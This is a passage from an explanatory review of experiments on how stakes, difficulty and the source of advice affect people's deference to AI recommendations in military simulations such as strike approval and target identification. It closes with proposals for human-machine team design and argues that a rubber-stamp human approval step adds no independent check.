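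Knowing the source therefore gave the human an advantage of about seven percentage points, much less than the 26-point gap between the first and third groups. The wording may explain part of the larger gap, because the first group said whose advice they would prefer to receive, while the others said which advice was more useful. Either way, a survey that asks people in the abstract whether they want a machine's moral advice will probably overstate how often they would reject it after reading it. The study did not vary the stakes, and participants judged advice to a stranger.

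*Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, the journal article behind Castelo and colleagues' summary, reports that people also trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective, but that describing a task differently can change this. In one experiment, participants could use an algorithm to predict a stock index. Their reliance on it averaged 0.22 when they read that feelings and intuition drive prices, and 0.41 when they read that prices depend on numerical indicators. Castelo and colleagues report in the summary that the difference almost disappeared (0.36 and 0.40) among participants who had also read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions.

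Moral content and financial stakes can also have separate effects. *Robo-investment aversion* (2020) describes a forecasting experiment in which people showed no general aversion to an algorithm, but used human advice differently depending on whether the investment was morally controversial. This difference need not come from the size of the loss, since an investor can lose as much on furniture shares as on tobacco shares. Identifying an aircraft is likewise a factual question, however many lives depend on it. An officer who prefers human moral judgment therefore has little reason to reject software that identifies the aircraft, but may have a reason to reject software that recommends shooting it down.

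### When accuracy pays

Experiments that tie money to accuracy do not consistently show that people follow AI advice less when they have something to lose. One would expect such a drop if stakes made people distrust AI. None of these experiments includes a human adviser, so none can show whether a change in how much people follow advice is specific to AI.

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, found that participants deferred more to wrong advice when the stakes were higher. They diagnosed a fictional bone disease from pictures of creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of the 40 pictures. In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and participants would keep a £1.50 bonus in full if they got at least 75 per cent right. In the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, its treatment was invasive, and participants risked a £4.50 bonus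 if they got less than 90 per cent right. Johnson paid everyone £4.50 in the end.

The high-stakes group took longer to make diagnoses with the AI but was no more accurate. It was also more likely to give a wrong diagnosis when the AI was wrong. When the AI contradicted participants who had been right on their own, the median participant in the high-stakes group kept the right answer 33 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent in the low-stakes group (p = 0.054). Median trust in the AI was 3.38 in both groups.

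These results are uncertain, partly because only 52 people remained in the analysis. Johnson reports a significant difference in decision time of 0.44 standard deviations, but with groups of 24 and 28 people, a difference of that size would normally give a two-tailed p-value of about 0.12. Both groups also gave the task a median importance rating of 5 out of 5, so it is unclear how much the manipulation changed what they felt was at stake. The manipulation made both the disease and its treatment more serious, so missing the disease and diagnosing it falsely both became more harmful. In that case, the threshold rule gives reason to expect more effort, but not a shift towards either diagnosis.

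Johnson's published estimates support a weaker claim than his abstract, which describes participants as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they took. In the low-stakes group, a decision that took one standard deviation longer had about three times the odds of preserving a correct diagnosis against wrong advice. In the high-stakes group, the estimates imply an odds ratio of 3.09 × 0.32, or about 0.99, so taking longer made almost no difference to whether participants deferred.

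Haduong and Smith also found that people put in more effort for little benefit. They asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than guessing. The workers gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, which was right half the time, and answered again. They always earned 50 cents for a correct answer, but in one condition they also lost 80 cents for a wrong one. The penalty was the same whichever answer was wrong, so it gave workers a reason to try harder but no reason to favour "genuine" or "fake".

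With the penalty, workers spent 40 per cent longer on their first answer and 10 per cent longer on the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Workers who saw no explanation became about 6 per cent worse at keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong. Those who saw explanations written by ChatGPT became worse both at keeping right answers and at accepting needed corrections. Those who saw the words behind the AI's prediction highlighted became better at using correct advice. Haduong and Smith reject their hypothesis that the threat of losing money would make workers rely on the AI more appropriately.

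In a third condition, workers earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. They rushed, taking 20 seconds on average, and became less accurate and worse at using advice. Some said they had just gone along with the AI. Dangerous situations often leave little time too. If a threat to a ship makes its crew more careful but leaves them only seconds to decide, the time pressure could increase their deference to the AI by more than the danger reduces it.

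Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments come closest to showing that stakes reduce deference to AI. Participants could answer or decline each of six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong. In three of the five experiments, with about 2,500 participants in total, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50 per cent sure. The other half lost nothing for a wrong answer.

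| Experiment | AI advice | Declined, no payment | Declined, payment | Correct, no payment | Correct, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| 2 | On request | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | None | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| 3 | On request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| 4 | None | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| 4 | Shown automatically | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

Payment made people ask for AI advice less often. Of the six questions, they asked for advice on 4.9 rather than 5.4 in the second experiment, and on 4.5 rather than 5.3 in the third. Those with access to the AI also gave more correct answers when they were paid. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked answers up elsewhere, so some of the improvement may have come from internet searches.

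Access to the AI still had a much larger effect than payment. Even when wrong answers cost money, people who could see the AI's advice rarely declined to answer. In the third experiment, paid participants with the AI lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, while those without it lost about three cents. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would make people more willing to decline, but less so when AI advice was available. They found no such interaction in any of the three experiments. Payment made people somewhat more cautious about answering, by roughly the same amount with or without the AI.

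The experiments may disagree because extra effort helps only when people can use it to find out whether the AI is right. People may discover that the AI is wrong about a film by trying harder to remember it or by looking it up. But studying a hotel review for longer reveals little if the review gives no clue about who wrote it, so people may end up following the AI for lack of better evidence. Johnson similarly suggests that his participants may have deferred to the AI under pressure because they found it hard to confirm their own diagnoses. If this explanation is right, high stakes should make operators better at rejecting wrong advice when they can check it against a clear picture, but should help much less when the deciding feature is hidden.

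## Stakes in simulated military decisions

In military simulations, the imagined consequences of decisions are deaths, and several of the experiments include both a human and a machine adviser. The simulations are therefore a more direct test of whether stakes change deference to AI than experiments that pay participants a few cents for a right answer. Results from the simulations conflict, partly because few of them varied the stakes.

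### A convoy with two advisers

In 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo plane were flying towards each other, and automated warning systems told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, apparently unaware of the second plane's path, told the first crew to descend. The first crew followed the controller, the second followed its warning system, and the planes collided. *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* (Pearson, Welk and colleagues, 2016) cites this accident as a reason to study what people do when a person and a machine disagree.

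In a computer task called Convoy Leader, participants choose one of three routes for a convoy through a hostile city. A map shows past roadside bombs and enemy territory, and one route is the safest by both measures. An intelligence officer recommends a different route based on his own information. Neither source supports the third route.

Lyons and Stokes had introduced the task in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation* (2011), with 40 participants. They created low-, moderate- and high-risk scenarios by changing how exposed the routes were to attack. Participants followed the human adviser less often when the risk was high, which Lyons and Stokes took to mean that they relied more on the map. But participants did not report different intentions to rely on the adviser and the map.

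Pearson and colleagues found something closer to the opposite with 126 students (average age 19). They gave all the students the same decision and varied only whether the map or the officer's video came first. After choosing a route, the students rated their trust in each source, their workload and how risky the situation felt. Those who saw more risk trusted the officer more (a standardised coefficient of 0.20, p = 0.009), and those who reported a heavier workload trusted the map less (−0.23, p = 0.007). These links are weak. Squaring the coefficients suggests that perceived risk accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust in the officer, and reported workload for about 5 per cent in trust in the map.

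The students' choices did not follow the same pattern. Slightly more of them took the officer's route than the map's, but the difference was not statistically significant, and neither perceived risk nor workload predicted which source they followed. The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because Lyons and Stokes found a change in behaviour but not in stated intentions, while Pearson and colleagues found differences in trust that did not extend to behaviour.

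The same task might also produce different results for other reasons. The students rated the risk last, so their trust in the officer could have influenced their sense of danger as easily as the reverse. A student who found him convincing might have concluded that the city was more dangerous. In Lyons and Stokes's experiment, the risk scenarios may have changed the evidence as well as the stakes. If the high-risk map showed more bombs along the officer's route, participants had a better reason to reject his advice. An experimenter could avoid this by keeping the map the same and changing what the convoy carries, for example from spare parts to wounded soldiers. Pearson and colleagues also question whether the human adviser's recommendations were consistent across the original scenarios.

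The map isn't much like an AI adviser either. Pearson and colleagues concede that it was not true automation, because participants had to work out its recommendation. They could see the reasons for the map's route but had to trust the officer about his. If people prefer evidence they can inspect when more is at stake, they would choose the map's route more often as the stakes rose, even if they had no preference for machines.

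A follow-up study, *Leading the Convoy*, compared the same students with 29 members of US special operations forces, whose average age was 38. The soldiers were significantly more likely to take the third route, which neither source had recommended (p = 0.011). They also perceived less risk than the students (3.1 against 4.5) and less workload (32 against 46). The soldiers may have trusted their own experience, although the third route looked more dangerous on the map's own measures than the route the map recommended. Because the groups differed in age and training, the comparison can't show that lower perceived risk made the soldiers more independent. Perceived risk also depends on who is judging the situation, so an experiment that only measures perceived risk may partly be measuring experience.

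### Approving a strike

Much stronger evidence that stakes matter comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare*, by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants considered proposed strikes based on intelligence from either human analysts or a replica of a real AI decision-support system for targeting. The project description, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, suggested that personnel might either defer to AI because it seems objective or prefer human analysts because nobody can hold a machine accountable.

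*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants in simulated strike decisions approved strikes more readily on intelligence from human officers than on intelligence from an AI system, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. Shereshevsky argues that this counts against a common assumption among legal scholars that officers will approve an AI's targets with little thought. Neither his essay nor the abstract of the article reporting the study gives the size of the difference.

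Shereshevsky also says the experiments found no evidence of automation bias, but participants who approved fewer strikes proposed by the AI than by analysts could still have approved too many of both. "Aversion" is also imprecise here, since rejecting an AI's target is a mistake only if the available evidence favours the strike.

The larger gap at high collateral damage does not necessarily mean that people distrust AI more when more lives are at stake. Collateral damage harms people even when the target is genuine, so it raises the confidence an officer needs before approving any strike. Suppose an officer values destroying a genuine target at 10 units and destroying a false one at zero. She thinks a human analyst's target has an 80 per cent chance of being genuine, and the AI's a 70 per cent chance. The strikes are then worth 8 and 7 units on average, and she approves a strike if its average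 value exceeds the expected harm to civilians.

| Expected harm to civilians | Target from the analyst (worth 8) | Target from the AI (worth 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Approve | Approve |
| 7.5 | Approve | Reject |
| 9 | Reject | Reject |

The officer has the same slight doubt about the AI in every row, but it affects her decision only when the expected harm is 7.5. In a group of officers with different beliefs, the gap between the two sources would grow as the expected harm rose, then shrink once most officers were rejecting every strike. Researchers could test this explanation by asking participants how likely each target is to be genuine. If the stakes themselves make people distrust AI, estimates for the AI's targets should fall as the expected harm rises.

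### What explanations changed

According to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced participants' aversion and led them to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky goes further, saying that more detailed information eliminated the gap between participants' responses to AI and human intelligence. Both descriptions could refer to the same result, because a gap that is no longer statistically significant may still exist.

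In the example above, explanations might have this effect by raising the officer's confidence in the AI's target from 70 to 80 per cent, so that she treats it like the analyst's. But the gap could also close because people become less willing to approve the analyst's strikes. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the article, the second experiment showed three pieces of source data with each strike. If the first experiment showed none, the effect of explanations is inferred by comparing the two experiments, and other differences between them might have contributed.

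A higher approval rate doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. An explanation helps if it lets an officer see whether a target is genuine, but it does harm if it makes a weak recommendation sound well founded. In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, explanations written by ChatGPT made people worse both at keeping right answers and at accepting corrections. To find out whether explanations improve decisions about strikes, researchers would need to include strikes that participants ought to reject and count how often the explanations lead participants to approve them.

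Reports from Gaza seem to contradict the experiments. Lavender, an Israeli system, reportedly identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war, and operators reportedly came to trust it so much that many approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Participants in the experiments may have behaved differently because they knew that researchers were watching, but the reports and the experiments also measure different things. An operator may approve targets quickly because her commanders expect it or because hundreds more are waiting, and she might approve a human analyst's targets just as quickly under the same conditions.

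### Identifying a target

Two other sets of experiments simulated decisions to kill and reached almost opposite conclusions about whether people defer to AI. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that most people deferred to random AI advice. Participants were 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. They first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike had caused. They learned that killing civilians and sparing enemies would both lead to innocent deaths, so they couldn't protect people just by refusing to fire.

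In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. They never found out whether they or the robot had been right.

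| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Made the opposite decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The students retained some ability to judge the advice. If their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot disagreed, the published figures imply that they changed about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. For the online adults, the same calculation gives 70 per cent of right answers and 62 per cent of wrong ones. This conflicts with Holbrook and colleagues' regression, in which wrong answers were more likely to change. Either the online adults' first answers were more accurate than usual in the rounds where the robot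 disagreed, or one of the published figures is wrong.

Holbrook and colleagues call this behaviour overtrust. Participants would have done better by ignoring the robot, but they received no feedback that could have shown them this. The online adults rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, so switching made sense given what they believed. Their mistake was rating the robot so highly without evidence of how well it performed.

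The robot's social behaviour made little difference to how often people switched. They switched in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a machine that showed its answers in a text box, and in 67.9 per cent with a humanoid that spoke and reacted to their choices. There was no human adviser for comparison, so a human partner who disagreed at random might have been just as persuasive.

Australian officer cadets showed no sign of heeding AI in a study by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* The researchers asked 81 cadets to play a gunner who protects a patrol with a remote-controlled weapon. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger, who might be carrying a gun, a phone or a camera, approached or walked past a patrol member. The rules allowed cadets to fire only after positively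 identifying hostile intent, so a weapon alone was not enough. In some clips, labels like those of a commercial image-recognition system named the objects on the screen, correctly or incorrectly.

The labels had no detectable effect on whether the cadets made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues think this was because the cadets were confident in what they could see. A longer paper on the same project, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues' *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, limits the conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes.

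The experiment could still have missed a modest effect. The 81 cadets judged 12 clips each, for a total of about 970 decisions. If correct labels, incorrect labels and no labels each appeared in a third of the clips, the margin of error for the difference between any two of these conditions would be roughly six to eight percentage points. An effect as small as that of difficulty in the aircraft survey would probably go undetected. A "rifle" label is also different from a recommendation to shoot, since a cadet could accept the label and still hold fire because the stranger wasn't aiming at anyone.

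Dobos and colleagues also describe a reason why high stakes might make people defer more. A person who follows a machine's recommendation can share the blame with it and so feel less guilt if the result is terrible, which some researchers call moral buffering. This motive should be strongest when lives are at stake. Neither experiment can test it, because the imagined stakes were high for everyone. The people who deferred in Holbrook's experiments might have deferred even more often if nothing had been at stake.

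### Advice about whose lives to risk

A study of US military cadets found that a robot and a human were about equally persuasive on a hypothetical moral question with millions of lives at stake. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 62 cadets to work for three months in a simulated command centre with either a humanoid robot adviser (41 cadets) or a human adviser who provided the same support (21 cadets). The cadets then considered an imaginary war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths. The options ranged from all the soldiers dying and all the civilians living, with about six million deaths, to the reverse, with about four million.

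After the cadets had chosen, their adviser sent them a written recommendation to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Among cadets with a robot adviser, 48.8 per cent changed their answer, compared with 47.6 per cent of those with a human adviser. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer the first time, 28 changed it again, including 16 who returned to their original answer.

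These numbers are too small to show that the advisers were equally influential. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 25 percentage points in the human's favour to about 27 in the robot's. No group answered again without advice, so some participants may have changed their answers simply because they reconsidered. Still, the result gives no sign that military trainees reject a machine's moral advice once they have worked with it for months. The earlier finding that people prefer human experts for ethical advice came from participants who judged advice given to strangers by sources the participants had never worked with.

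Senior officers are more cautious about AI when they consider lethal uses in the abstract. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The survey used a conjoint experiment, which randomly combines several features in each description to estimate how much each one matters. Nearly 100 officers each rated nine scenarios, according to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. They reported more trust in AI for strategic decisions when its purpose was not lethal, when it was precise, and when humans kept some control. International oversight also raised their trust.

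The lethal purpose is the feature closest to a change in stakes, and it lowered trust, as one would expect if people became warier of AI when lives are at risk. But the officers did not rate human advisers, and they might have been more cautious about human advice on lethal operations too. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but the officers might have meant different things by it. For example, international oversight might make an officer more comfortable with a system without making her think it more reliable. The officers also saw no recommendations, so the survey can't show whether they would defer to one.

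### What could reconcile the results

The table sets out what each study varied and measured.

| Study | Participants | Compared AI or automation with a human? | Varied the stakes? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyons and Stokes | 40 people | Yes | Yes, exposure to attack | Less reliance on the human at high risk |
| Pearson and colleagues | 126 students | Yes | No, measured perceived risk | More trust in the human among those who saw more risk; no difference in choices |
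| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Yes | Yes, collateral damage | More approval with human intelligence, especially at high damage |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 students and online adults | No | No | Most people gave way to random advice |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | No | No | No detectable effect of AI labels |
| Tossell and colleagues | 62 US cadets | Yes | No | Similar influence for robot and human |
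| Lushenko | Nearly 100 US officers | No | Partly, lethal or non-lethal use | Less stated trust for lethal use |

Holbrook's results and those from Israel may be compatible. Holbrook and colleagues show that people often defer to AI in a decision that feels grave. The Israeli experiments show that people approve fewer strikes when an AI recommends them than when a human does, and that this gap grows with the expected harm. The same person might, for example, defer to a robot in 60 per cent of disagreements and to a human analyst in 75 per cent.

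Only two studies, Lyons and Stokes and the Israeli study, varied the stakes and included a human adviser, and they found opposite effects. The Israeli study deserves much more weight because it was about 50 times larger and tested military personnel on a copy of a real system. The tasks also differed. Participants could refuse a proposed strike if they doubted it, but they had to send the convoy along one of three routes. The convoy task put the participant's own troops in danger, while the strikes mostly endangered civilians.

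People facing high stakes may favour whichever source lets them see its reasons. In the convoy task, that source was the map. An AI that proposes a target without explanation gives an officer little to inspect. This would also explain why more detailed information closed the gap in Israel. But a human analyst's unexplained recommendation is no easier to inspect than a machine's. People might prefer the analyst's because they assume that the analyst has reasons and would give them if asked. An experiment could test this by telling participants that they can't contact the analyst.

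Identifying a target and deciding to attack it may also call for different amounts of caution. In both of Holbrook's experiments, participants identified targets and decided whether to fire. Those who had first seen an enemy had about 1.6 times the odds of changing their identification compared with those who had first seen civilians. For the decision to fire, the odds ratio was 2.1 among the students and 2.3 among the online adults. People were therefore more willing to drop a plan to attack than to adopt one. Some of this was probably reluctance to kill, not deference, because participants who still thought the target was an enemy but chose not to fire also counted as reversing. The results suggest that it would be easier for an AI to talk people out of an attack than into one. If so, people will look more resistant to AI in a study of approving attacks than in a study of identifying targets.

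Military background might explain some of the disagreement, since Holbrook's participants were civilians and the West Point cadets had followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. But it can't explain all of it, because nearly half of Tossell's cadets changed a decision about millions of lives after reading a short recommendation.

What people say about AI is a poor guide to whether they will follow its advice. In the original convoy experiment, participants' choices changed even though their stated intentions stayed the same. In the later one, trust varied without a change in choices. Lushenko's officers might therefore follow AI recommendations they said they would distrust, or reject ones they said they would trust. Even the choices participants made in these studies were simulated, so nobody had to live with having killed someone.

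### Hard decisions with high stakes

None of these experiments varied difficulty and stakes together, so the combined effect of the two is largely unknown. If difficulty makes people defer more and higher stakes make them more cautious about AI, the effects might cancel out, or one might outweigh the other.

Comparing the identification experiments suggests that high imagined stakes do not stop people from deferring on hard tasks. Both groups made simulated decisions about whether to kill someone. The Australian cadets could see what the stranger was holding, and AI labels had no detectable influence on them. Holbrook's participants had to remember a symbol they had glimpsed among seven others, and most deferred to the advice. The comparison is rough because the participants, the form of the advice and the measures all differed.

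Holbrook's experiments provide better evidence. The students who kept their answers when the robot disagreed had rated their initial confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who switched. For the online adults, the figures were 67 and 50. Uncertainty was therefore associated with deference even when people were thinking about children being killed. However, confidence was not randomly assigned, and people who are generally unsure of themselves may also be more willing to follow advice.

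In the Israeli results, participants favoured human intelligence when they had little information about a strike, but not when they had more detail. Less information makes a strike harder to judge, so difficulty seems to have favoured the human adviser. In the experiments on counting people in photographs, by contrast, it slightly favoured the algorithm. Perhaps people turn to a machine for hard counting tasks but to a person when deciding whether the evidence justifies killing. An officer facing an obscure case with many civilians nearby may be especially inclined to prefer an analyst, but the published descriptions do not show whether the amount of information had a larger effect when collateral damage was high.

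Workload might have a different effect. Pearson and colleagues cite 2004 research by Biros and colleagues in which people relied more on automation when their workload was higher, but the students in their own study trusted the map less when their workload felt heavier. They suggest that busy people have less attention for judging whether a tool is trustworthy. Both results could hold, because an operator with no time to check a system may follow it while trusting it less. In Pearson's study, however, workload did not predict which source the students followed. The questionnaire also measured workload unreliably, partly because it asked about physical effort in a task done with a mouse.

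AI targeting can raise the workload and the stakes together. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. An officer who rejects a doubtful strike when she has time to study it might approve the same strike when it is the last of 50 she reviews that day, and the experiments on collateral damage do not rule this out.

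A proper test would need eight conditions, combining AI or human advice, easy or hard cases, and low or high stakes. If people defer in about half of their disagreements with an adviser, a study would need about 800 disagreements to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between two conditions. Detecting whether higher stakes change AI's advantage on hard cases by the same 10 points would take about 16 times as many, or roughly 12,500. If each participant disagreed with the adviser six times and those decisions were independent, the study would need about 2,100 people, slightly more than took part in the two Israeli experiments combined.

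## What the findings mean for human-machine teams

In a human-machine team, people and automated systems share a task under a stated division of work and authority. Suppose a team has to identify 1,000 contacts (aircraft, ships or vehicles detected by its sensors). The operator is right about 90 per cent of the 800 easy contacts and 60 per cent of the 200 hard ones. The aid is right on 80 per cent of each kind, and the operator can't check its advice.

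| Who decides | Errors on easy contacts | Errors on hard contacts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Aid alone | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Operator, deferring only on hard contacts | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| The same rule, with an aid 55% accurate on hard contacts | 80 | 90 | 170 |

Working alone, the operator makes fewer errors than the aid. The team still does best if she follows the aid on the hard contacts. But if the aid is only 55 per cent accurate on those, the same rule produces 170 errors, and she would make fewer by ignoring the aid.

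Teams need to know how accurate an aid is at each level of difficulty, because its average accuracy can be high even when it is often wrong about hard cases. For example, an aid that is right about 690 of 800 easy contacts and 110 of 200 hard ones is 80 per cent accurate overall, but only 55 per cent accurate on the hard ones.

Operators probably wouldn't find the best rule on their own. In the aircraft survey, people deferred in roughly 43 per cent of disagreements in the easier rounds and 50 per cent in the harder ones. If the operator deferred to the 80 per cent aid at those rates, couldn't tell its good advice from its bad, and made errors independently of it, she would make about 114 errors on the easy contacts and 60 on the hard ones. That total of 174 is more than she would make alone. She would be right to defer more often on the hard contacts, but the difference between the two rates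 is far too small.

The rule also requires her to recognise which contacts are hard. If she sorts only four-fifths of each kind correctly, and her sorting mistakes are unrelated to anyone's identification errors, the team makes 144 errors. That is 16 fewer than she would make working alone, compared with 40 fewer if she sorted every contact correctly.

These totals count every error equally. If a wrong attack is much worse than a missed threat, the team may need another check before it fires, even when the operator and the aid agree.

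### When to automate, advise or leave a case to people

A team can also divide cases by how confident the aid is. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) developed a method for this and tested it on fact-checking. American adults judged online whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The AI model GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted its estimates so that, for example, about 70 per cent of the statements it rated at 70 per cent were true.

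Their method relies on one curve, V(x), which is the probability that a person answers correctly after learning that the AI's estimate is x. If the AI decides by itself, it is right with a probability of x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should therefore decide a case when:

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

In a July 2024 study, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements. They were right 62 per cent of the time when the AI's estimate was 50 per cent, so their judgement improved on the AI's. They would have done better to follow the AI when its estimate was below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent.

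In September 2024, about 2,000 other people tested five ways of dividing the work. The table also includes the accuracy of the AI alone.

| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without AI advice | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels of AI estimate | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
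| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without advice | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% |

AI advice helped when people had to decide every case, but letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about added another 2.6 percentage points. Once the AI was deciding those cases, showing people its estimates for the rest made almost no difference, because its estimates contained little useful information when it was uncertain.

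People followed the AI too little mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's information would add only 0.1. In an earlier study, by contrast, professional radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice. If so, intelligence analysts may need different help from the amateurs in this experiment.

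The method transfers to military work better than the numbers do. An armed force would have to estimate its own curve from cases where it knows the truth, and in wartime it may never learn who was in a building it struck. The aid's estimates also stay accurate only while new cases resemble old ones. An enemy who learns which features the software relies on can cause it to give wrong answers with high confidence, and this rule removes people from exactly those cases.

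The study differs from military work in other ways too. Participants reported using outside sources for 64 per cent of the statements in the first stage, which an operator with ten seconds to decide can't do. Their judgments were only weakly correlated with the AI's, whereas an operator and an aid reading the same radar track may often make the same mistake. The study also counted all errors equally. Its method can accommodate other goals, but a commander would have to decide how many missed threats are as bad as one attack on a friendly aircraft.

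Letting the AI decide is delegation, and accuracy is not the only reason to keep a person responsible for decisions to kill. The result is easier to apply to decisions that someone can later reverse, such as sorting satellite images for review.

The best division of decisions between people and AI also changes as aids improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, people should still decide 13.9 per cent of the statements. But this would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points over letting the AI decide everything, compared with a gain of 2.3 points for GPT-4o on the same statements.

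### Measures that might improve a team's decisions

Where people make the final decision, an organisation can ask them to record a judgment before they see the aid's advice. It is uncertain whether this improves the final decision. The aircraft experiments required a first answer from everyone, so they can't show what effect giving one had. In the simulated drone strikes, most people gave up their recorded answer when the robot disagreed, while the students who searched for camouflaged soldiers mostly stuck with their own answers despite the aid's better record.

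The stronger reason to record first judgments is that they let an organisation measure deference in real operations. Recording one might take a few seconds for a radar contact but much longer for a strike that requires an analyst to read a whole file. Recording them for only a random sample of cases would take less time and still reveal a pattern of deference.

Studies give mixed support for showing people evidence they can check. More detailed information closed the gap between AI and human advice in the Israeli strike experiments, but written explanations made people worse at judging hotel reviews. Evidence is most likely to help if it is quick to inspect and would look different if the advice were wrong. An image of the target with the suspected launcher marked meets these conditions better than a paragraph explaining the software's high confidence. Any added information also takes time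 to read.

Better evidence supports reporting accuracy by type of case. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw the AI's estimate for each statement were right about 3.5 percentage points more often than those who saw none. Three levels of confidence worked as well as exact figures, so the display can be simple. General assurances are a poor substitute. In the aircraft survey, describing an aid as extensively tested slightly increased switching, although the description gave no information about which cases the aid got right.

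The main burden is testing. If an aid gets 80 per cent of 50 hard test cases right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 69 to 91 per cent. With 200 cases, the range narrows to about 74 to 86 per cent. A force would need samples of this size for each type of case that matters, and new ones whenever the software or the enemy's tactics changed.

Training people on an aid's failures might plausibly help, but this has hardly been tested. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but they were not randomly assigned to their training. Kahn and colleagues draw on case studies to recommend training alongside better design and procedures. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, proposes that units practise working when AI is wrong, manipulated or unavailable, much as they practise with map and compass in case GPS fails.

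Such exercises would give operators practice at noticing failures that are rare in a reliable system. They could also teach operators to distrust a good aid, especially if the staged errors are on easy cases. Showing operators their own mistakes next to the aid's would help prevent this and also address the overconfidence that Agarwal and colleagues found.

A second reviewer helps only to the extent that her errors differ from the first reviewer's. Suppose the first reviewer misses 40 of 100 wrong recommendations. If the second also misses 40 per cent, independently, only 16 will get past both. But if 30 of the 40 are impossible to spot in the image they both use, at least 30 will get through. The second reviewer should therefore have a different source of evidence and should not see the first reviewer's decision until she has made her own.

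None of the experiments on AI advice described so far tested second reviewers, and evidence from aviation is discouraging. Hay describes NASA experiments in which crews with automated checklists followed wrong cues more often than crews with paper ones, and talked to each other less before deciding. Reviewers who use the same chatbot may also come to think alike. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* describes an Air Force Research Laboratory paper about this risk. Adding reviewers also takes more staff and time, and each may check less carefully because they expect the others to catch mistakes.

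Extra time for high-stakes cases is the measure with the weakest support when used on its own. In the experiments on hotel reviews and bone disease, people with more to lose took longer but were hardly more accurate. Extra time helps if the team uses it to gather information, for example by flying a drone past the building again. A rule that specifies which check to make is therefore better than one that only requires the reviewer to wait. In air defence, there may be no time to wait or to check, as was the case for the captain of the *Vincennes*.

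### Why a human approval step is not enough

A reviewer who approves every recommendation adds nothing to the team's accuracy. In the example of 1,000 contacts, the team would make the same 200 errors as the aid and record each one as a human decision. To judge independently, a reviewer needs evidence that did not come from the aid, enough time to consider it, and the freedom to reject the aid's recommendations.

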